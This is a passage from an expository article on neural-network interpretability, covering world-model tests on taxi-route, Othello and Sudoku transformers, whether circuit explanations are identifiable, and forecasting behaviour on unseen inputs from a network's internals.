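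The signal is weakest when a ride has already taken many moves and the goal is still far away. Vafa's map test produced many such rides, because its origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. In ordinary rides, 0.1 per cent of states came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. In a rerun of the map test, the share was 5.4 per cent, and those states accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves that ended rides.

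This may explain the strange map. A network that confuses one intersection with another can output a move that is legal only at the second, and the drawing algorithm then adds a street that does not exist. The random errors in Vafa's comparison would not have had this pattern.

Most mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves, and 91 per cent were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal, and it can use earlier positions to correct itself. Results from the inductive bias probe had suggested that networks group states by their legal next moves instead of learning the states. The taxi network groups intersections this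 way but still tells them apart.

To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move. The share of map-test rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of detour rides that reached their goal rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This shows that the later layers can turn a position into legal moves in unfamiliar conditions, but not that the network could have found its position unaided, since the intervention supplied it. More than a quarter of detour rides still failed, so position errors may not be the only problem.

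Scores on the compression test turned out to depend on the distance to the goal rather than on whether the correct intersection could be read from the network. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. A pair fails if even one move in any of 30 continuations has a probability of 1 per cent or less after the second route. With a distant goal, a continuation is about 85 moves long, so one trial covers roughly 2,500 moves. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the goal, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest goals to 0.17 for the farthest.

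Vafa's group defined recovering the map as allowing exactly the legal sequences of moves, and the random-walk network fails by that definition. But the later work shows that incoherent routes don't imply an incoherent map inside the network.

### A network with a poor map

The same measures give very different results for the networks trained on shortest routes. Each network's position was read on held-out rides of the same kind as its training rides.

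| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered by probing | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Map-test rides with no illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
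| Detour rides that reach the goal | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can distinguish a model that tracks mechanisms from one that only fits curves. All three networks almost always make legal moves on familiar routes, but the internal measures distinguish the one that can handle detours from the two that can't. The shortest-path networks represent the direction of the goal fairly well but hardly represent the street layout. Heading towards the goal works well as a heuristic until a detour forces the taxi off its route.

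The kind of route in the training data is more likely to explain the difference between the maps than network size or the amount of data. The shortest-path network is much smaller than the random-walk network and had far less training data. But the noisy-shortest-path network, whose map is just as poor, is as large as the random-walk network and processed more data in training (8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion). Random walks include examples of what happens after a move away from the goal, which are rare in shortest routes.

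The result depends on how researchers read the position from the network. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe found the correct intersection 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for the method based on averages. The figure of 12.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks information about position for most of Manhattan. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages. A researcher who used only a linear probe would have scored these networks at 91 and 99 per cent and missed most of the difference between them.

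Among networks with good maps, a better map does not guarantee better navigation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. By Beckmann and colleagues' measures, one of these networks completed 77.5 per cent of detours, although its map scored no better overall than the large network's. It lost track of its position at 0.56 per cent of steps, compared with 1.52 per cent for the large network.

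A detour changes the taxi's position, just as a push changes a planet's velocity. Closing a street would change the map itself, and these networks have no input that could indicate a closure. Even the best of them would keep routing taxis down the closed street, just as the planet predictor with a fixed GM predicts incorrectly when the sun's mass increases.

### Othello boards

In Othello, a player who places a disc flips every opposing disc caught in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the state of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists from 20 million random games. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

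To rule out memorised games, they trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. The network could still have memorised local rules, because the same captures occur in games with different openings.

A small nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square with an error of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe read a different disc on one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have seen these unreachable boards in training, so this is strong evidence that it uses its internal representation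 of the board to find legal moves.

Linear probes did much worse, with errors above 20 per cent, so the network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. If black is +1 and white is −1, for both the disc and the player to move, a disc is "mine" when the product of the two is +1. A linear probe can't compute this product, so it can easily recover whether a disc is "mine" but not its colour, even though either can be worked out from the other once we know whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was 99.6 per cent accurate. Nanda and colleagues could then flip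 an encoded disc by adding a vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per board.

The network can also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board state. As the board fills up, any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board state and a shortcut.

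*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, also learn the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

### Does a board built from narrow rules count?

In 2024, a group of researchers traced how individual neurons in Li's network compute the board. One neuron, for example, shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, such as when the disc on B4 is already "mine". Rules in later layers then correct the error. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board with a large collection of such heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

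The network may not be able to do it any other way, because replaying a game of 60 moves takes up to 60 updates in order and the network has eight layers. It also can't look up the finished board from the previous move, because that board is available only after the layer where it would be needed.

Finding legal moves from the board is different because the general rule can be written as a complete list of patterns. A move is legal if an unbroken line of opposing discs leads from the chosen square to one of the player's own discs. An 8 × 8 board has only 1,036 such patterns, about 17 for each playable square, and a network that had them all would have the exact rule rather than an approximation. The researchers found neurons in the later layers that matched three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, and about 90 per cent by a looser standard.

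So the network encodes the board and uses it, but it does not update the board by Othello's rule. Even so, when Vafa and colleagues replaced up to half of its moves with random legal ones, at least 97 per cent of its games stayed valid. When they replaced one move in ten for another of Li's networks, trained on about 110,000 championship games, 5 per cent stayed valid. A network can therefore track the game using narrow rules if it has learned all of them in training.

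A network with a general capture rule should behave differently from one with a separate rule for each place when it meets cases missing from its training. Suppose we removed from the training data every game with a diagonal capture ending in one particular corner. The first network would still handle such captures, because they work like those in the other corners, but the second would have no rule for that corner. We could reasonably say that Li's network tracks the board but not the general rule for how the board changes.

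### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move that traps five discs in a row flips only the two at the ends. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

The network uses largely the same encoding for both games. Directions from a probe trained on one game can edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 identifies which game is being played from the squares on which the two boards would differ. When Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit before any move had shown which game it was, they could change which rules the network followed. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, the share on ordinary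 Othello's moves rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered in one direction and fell to 0.01 when they steered in the other.

Unlike the planet predictor with a fixed GM, this network has a variable that represents which laws apply. A test can easily miss such a variable. Disabling the circuit reduced the probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it made moves that are legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times more likely. Researchers who tested the network only where the two games agree would learn little about this circuit.

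The network keeps both boards only when doing so is useful. In another variant, trapped discs disappear, and a random game soon contains a move that ordinary Othello forbids. Of 20 million such games, about 19 are still compatible with both sets of rules at move 10. On these games, the network encodes the ordinary board with 99 per cent accuracy and the variant's board with 67 per cent.

### Rows, columns and boxes

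Researchers can also underestimate a network by looking for the wrong kind of state. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer to fill in Sudoku grids one digit at a time, and it solved 97.5 per cent of them. When they probed for the digit in each cell, as others had done for the squares in Othello, the probes were never more than 80 per cent accurate.

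They then used linear probes to predict whether each digit was already present in each row, column and 3 × 3 box. The probes predicted all 27 × 9 = 243 of these yes-or-no facts perfectly from the middle layers. A digit may go in an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box, so these facts, together with which cells are empty, determine which placements the rules allow. They are therefore closer to the puzzle's state than a picture of the grid is.

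The network also uses them. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. This changed the network's top prediction in 99 per cent of cases. When they made the edit at layer 3 or 4, about three quarters of the new predictions were legal placements, so the edit had mostly redirected the computation rather than broken it.

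In the last layer, 91 neurons each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for one cell lowered the network's probability of filling that cell by 0.59 but did not lower its probability of filling the other.

### What a known, finite world makes easy

Beckmann and colleagues could average the network's activations for every intersection because Manhattan has only a few thousand. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, or about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations if we ignore which ones can occur. Nobody can do that for every combination, so Li's group had to assume that the network encodes the board square by square. That assumption was right for Othello but would have been wrong for Sudoku. For a network trained on general text, nobody has a list of states or knows how to divide them into parts.

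Edits are easy to score in a deterministic world. In the teleportation test, exactly one move leads from T to the goal. If the world involved chance, the right edit would change the probabilities of several outcomes, and researchers would need to know how much each should change. Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their tests is that they apply only to finite, deterministic worlds.

Small worlds are also easier for the network to learn. The random-walk data contain 4.7 billion tokens for 4,580 intersections, or about a million visits to each. Few situations come up that often in ordinary text, so a network trained on text may have to rely on heuristics where the taxi network could learn a map.

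Some methods need less prior knowledge. A sparse autoencoder searches activations for recurring directions without labels for what they represent. Beckmann and colleagues got their first hint of the goal compass this way, but they still needed the coordinates of the intersections to recognise that the directions pointed towards the goal.

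## Whether more than one explanation can pass the tests

When Beckmann and colleagues gave the taxi network a false position, it usually chose the right move for that position, and they concluded that it uses a map. The result supports that conclusion only if rival explanations would have failed the same test. Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as in the three taxi networks on familiar routes, and looking inside the networks is supposed to show which mechanism each one uses. But several explanations can also fit a single network, even when researchers can see every activation. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the evidence that a method allows. Copernicus's system was not identifiable from planetary positions, because Tycho's fitted them equally well.

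### Two ways to add around a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that such networks might use. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle.

In the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is. To add the angles, a network that stores each number as a pair of coordinates has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can perform this multiplication.

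In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, the angle of the answer. The network doesn't need to multiply its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units easily compute absolute values. The method works poorly for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

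If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but only the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to compare two networks, one whose attention was fixed so that it could only add its inputs, and one that learned its attention.

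| Measurement | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures whether small changes to the two inputs, a and b, affect the output in the same way. They should if the network adds the inputs, but not if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the distance between a and b explains most of the variation in the correct answer's score. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

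These measurements are good evidence that the first network isn't a clock. The evidence that the second one is a clock is weaker, because other algorithms could also have asymmetric gradients. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had released, looking at the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. If a network adds angles, the points for all pairs (a, b) should lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as they would under the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The differences that Zhong's group measured between the two networks are still real, but they may not mean that one is a clock and the other a pizza.

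The number of algorithms also depends on how finely we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. Because the modulus, 59, is prime, the sets can't be exact remainder classes, so each group's neurons respond to numbers that are close together on that group's circle.

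This dispute matters less to the question of tracking than it may seem, because the networks get every sum right under either description. Any practical difference between the algorithms would be in which sums they get wrong when there is noise, since a pizza network's signal is weakest when the two numbers being added are represented at nearly opposite points on a circle.

### Matrices or cosets

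The second ambiguity appeared when researchers explained networks trained on other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The network receives two shuffles and is trained to output the result of combining them.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), explained these networks with representation theory, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network learns these matrices, multiplies them and computes the answer from the product. For addition modulo 113, the account explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the outputs. In one network trained on shuffles of five items, it explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the weights that encode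 the inputs but only 59 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under identical conditions and found, as McCracken and colleagues recount, that the networks use cosets instead. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. To tell whether a combined shuffle belongs to it, we only need to know where the first shuffle puts the top card and where the second moves the card in that place. A network that checks enough cosets can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying whole matrices.

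Both accounts can fit the same weights. We can write each shuffle as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the top card moves to third place. These matrices are a representation of the group, and each entry records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. Weights that match the matrices therefore also match the cosets, so researchers have to look at what the network does with them next to tell the accounts apart.

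In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues re-examined such networks and found structure that both accounts had missed. They tested their own account by using it to prove how accurate a network must be. This test is demanding because the proof fails if the account leaves out a step that the network's accuracy depends on. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

### Scoring explanations of an XOR network

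Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which a network and an algorithm give the same output, is a common score for explanations. A small network that computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, shows what it can and can't rule out. The network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

We count the output as on if it is above 0.5.

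| Inputs (A, B) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ stands for "A or B", h₂ stands for "A and B", and the output is on if "or" is on and "and" is off. To test h₁, we copy its value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), h₁ becomes 2 while h₂ stays at 0, so the output is 2, which counts as on. In the hypothesized algorithm, the same change turns "or" on and leaves "and" off, so the output is also on.

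Any of the four inputs can be the source and any can be the base, so each variable has 16 swaps. The hypothesis passes all of them, so it scores 1 for both variables.

A rival hypothesis has the same two variables, but its output is on whenever they differ. It also gets all four ordinary inputs right, because "and" is never on while "or" is off. Copying h₁ from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) creates that combination. The network's output is then −2, or off, while the rival's is on. The rival therefore scores 15/16, which shows that activation interventions can reject explanations that ordinary inputs cannot.

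Another algorithm can pass these tests. It counts how many inputs are on and turns its output on if the count is one. If we match the count to both neurons together, each swap replaces the whole hidden layer, and this algorithm also scores 1. So we can't tell from a perfect score whether the network combines two logical tests or uses a single count.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR and searched for explanations of it in two ways. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check exhaustively.

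First, they tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for readings of each of these circuits, where a reading assigns every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

Second, they started from algorithms, testing two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly. Between them, they had 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

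The first total overstates the problem. In the appendix, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. The first two differ only in the last gate, and only for a combination of values that never occurs on real inputs. They differ no more than our first two hypotheses about h₁ and h₂ did, and a swap might likewise tell them apart. The 159 placements are more worrying because they had already passed the swaps.

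Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, probably because a network that computes more functions with the same number of neurons has fewer unused parts that could support a second explanation.

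In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' computation. But these layers were only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about transformers.

Redundancy is one reason more than one explanation can pass the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input to two neurons, P and Q, and turns its output on if either is on. P alone reproduces the behaviour, as do Q alone and both together. We can't use simplicity to choose between P and Q, because they are equally small and play identical roles. We can distinguish the circuits by intervening on activations. If we force P on while the input is off, the output turns on, which rules out the circuit containing only Q. Forcing Q on rules out the circuit containing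 only P in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests. In a large network, researchers generally don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, and requiring evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. In the example, the second requirement would rule out an explanation based on P alone, because Q also affects the output. Extra criteria help when an explanation can fail them for different reasons. If they all use the same ordinary inputs, an explanation that passes one may pass the others for the same reason.

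### A map that does the work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers also need a map that translates between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task if this map can be any reversible function. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has activations that lead to it.

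The proof works because an arbitrary map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can assign that pattern the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the map can translate the new values back into activations that the later layers turn into the required output, so the match comes from the map regardless of what the network was computing.

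The researchers also trained such maps on language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they can't do the task.

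Sutter and colleagues found two signs that could have exposed this. One map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. When they allowed only linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the network's own performance during training and approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained network. This supports restricting the maps, although the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring linear ones. Some networks may store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it.

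The planet predictors show why the restriction matters for tracking. A sufficiently flexible map can convert the ellipse-fitter's stored values into a position and velocity and back. It could therefore match the ellipse-fitter to an algorithm that computes gravity. Every swap would succeed on undisturbed orbits, so the ellipse-fitter would get a perfect score for a mechanism it doesn't use. A linear map couldn't make the conversion, but it would also fail a network that stored position and velocity nonlinearly, even if that network did compute gravity. Testing the map on pushed planets would give better evidence than either restriction or flexibility alone.

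### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking interpretability methods in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on networks with random parameters.

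The test compares the trained network's score with the scores of B randomised copies. If k of the copies score at least as high, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat probes on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

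What researchers learn from randomising a model depends on which parts they randomise. In another language model, Pythia-160m, the paper probed for the latitude and longitude of named places and randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The probe did somewhat better on the trained layers than on the randomised ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. The trained layers therefore add something to the map of places, but most of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings.

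Comparing a trained network with randomised copies can show that an explanation depends on training, but it doesn't help us choose between two explanations that both beat the copies. It is also too easy a test for identifying a model that tracks mechanisms, because a curve-fitter is trained too and may beat a random network by a wide margin. A better comparison is a second trained network that is just as accurate on familiar data but is known to fail when the causes change. The shortest-path taxi networks were used this way because they also made legal moves but could not handle detours.

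### How much ambiguity matters

A researcher doesn't need a unique explanation to tell a mechanism-tracking model from a curve-fitter. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If both fitted a model that predicts a planet's motion equally well, the researcher wouldn't have to choose between them before deciding whether the model tracks the planet. It is enough that every explanation that passes the tests implies the same response to a change in the causes.

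Ambiguity is harmful when the surviving explanations imply different responses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation network with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form of a word. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could stand for "doctor" or "male", and similar sentences can't be used to determine which. If it stands for "doctor", the network is using a stereotype. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor would separate the two readings, because the neuron should respond if it stands for "doctor" and stay inactive if it stands for "male". Running the network more times on the original data would not help, and neither would comparing it with random networks.

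Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state exactly which causal claim their evidence supports. If changing a language model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. The result doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new kinds of request. Following the advice doesn't produce that evidence, but it clarifies what is missing. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

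Others are content with any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that was settled this way. Critics had pointed out that an activation intervention can switch on a dormant pathway, so that the explanation misrepresents how the network normally works. Defenders replied that the explanation was still useful for predicting and manipulating the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but a poor one for someone who wants to know whether it tracks a mechanism, because a pathway that only works when a researcher activates it won't help the network when the world changes. Prediction and control are still useful evidence if the tests include changes to the causes.

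## Forecasting behaviour on unseen inputs from a network's internals

Explanations that fit a network equally well on familiar inputs may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by examining the network only on familiar inputs, writing down what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and then running it on those. Lee and colleagues think interpretability researchers should have to make such forecasts. They rate four common families of methods on whether the resulting claims are predictive, reproducible and falsifiable, and find that none meets all three standards.

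### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ran the most direct version of this test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid, using training strings that fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from left to right.

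The two rules give different results for `())(()`. It has three brackets of each kind, so it passes the counting rule. If we add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one, the running total goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The −1 at the third bracket breaks the nesting rule. The researchers trained only on strings that satisfied both rules or neither, in equal numbers.

Which rule is correct depends on what the labels are for. A programmer checking code needs the nesting rule, but counting is enough to check that a box holds equal numbers of two parts. The study therefore tests which of the two rules a network follows, which is easier than testing whether it tracks a mechanism in the world.

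All 270 networks labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting, which a network should accept if it counts and reject if it checks nesting. Of the 270, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, and only three rejected every one. To score their forecasts, the researchers classed a network as checking nesting if it rejected more than half.

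### Heads that track violations

When a network reaches the end of a string, each attention head gives every earlier symbol a weight. The string `())(((` has running totals of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so its third bracket is a violation. If a head gives the six brackets weights of 0.10, 0.08, 0.45, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.3 picks out only the violation, so the head tracks violations on this string. It would also track them if it gave a high weight to every bracket except the third.

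The researchers called a head hierarchical if it passed this test on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other brackets. A network that only counts does not need such a head, because counting ignores order. The researchers therefore forecast that networks with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule.

Networks with one layer never had hierarchical heads and never learned nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule by the researchers' standard, but only 68 per cent of those that followed the rule had such a head. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can check nesting with attention spread evenly over the string, so some networks may do it without any visible sign.

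The researchers also compared forecasts based on the heads with forecasts based only on the training settings. These settings were the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks parameters the network doesn't need. Each score below is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

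| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out networks | Networks with settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a new network was trained like earlier ones, its training settings predicted its behaviour better than its internals did. The internals were more useful when the settings were new. Attention statistics such as the largest weight take no account of nesting, yet they predicted behaviour as well as the heads did. However, these statistics had to be fitted to networks with known outcomes, whereas the rule about heads came from an idea about how nesting works.

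### Flattening the attention

The researchers tested whether the heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks whose heads always attended to violations became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Networks with what the researchers call sign-matching heads became better at it. These heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation; otherwise they attend to the other brackets. The sign-matching heads had therefore been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence was evidence of it.

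This result applies only to heads sorted by what they do on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the forecasts, flattening tended to weaken the nesting rule whichever type of head a network had.

Flattening the heads' attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Counting is enough to label every familiar string, and a model can count with uniform attention because the average of the +1s and −1s is zero exactly when the counts match. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

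### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise.

| String | In training? | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `())(((` | Yes | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(()` | No | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
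| `)()(()` | No | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The first-symbol rule accepts every valid training string and about half of the invalid ones, so it would be right about 75 per cent of the time in training. These networks were right at least 99 per cent of the time, so they must use something more accurate on familiar strings.

The researchers suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a circuit left over from early in training, when the first bracket is a useful clue. The network later learns to count, and on familiar strings the counting outweighs the old circuit. But the old circuit remains, and on unfamiliar strings it outweighs the counting. Two findings support this. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and weight decay would tend to remove unneeded circuits. Also, one-layer networks that ended up counting had often gone through a stage where they accepted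 and rejected unfamiliar strings at the rates the first-symbol rule would give. But the researchers did not locate the circuit, so this remains a hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, "this network counts brackets" would be a faithful account of everything the network does on familiar strings. Deleting the leftover circuit would make no difference on those strings, so the usual tests would not reveal it. But the account would wrongly predict that the network accepts `)()(()`. The forecast based on heads correctly rules out nesting for these networks, but it does not predict a third rule, which the researchers discovered from the networks' answers to unfamiliar strings.

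Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem when they simplified networks to explain them. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, then compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Another simplification, in which the layer attends to a single earlier symbol, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified account can therefore make a network look less or more robust than it is.

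### Turning English statements into questions

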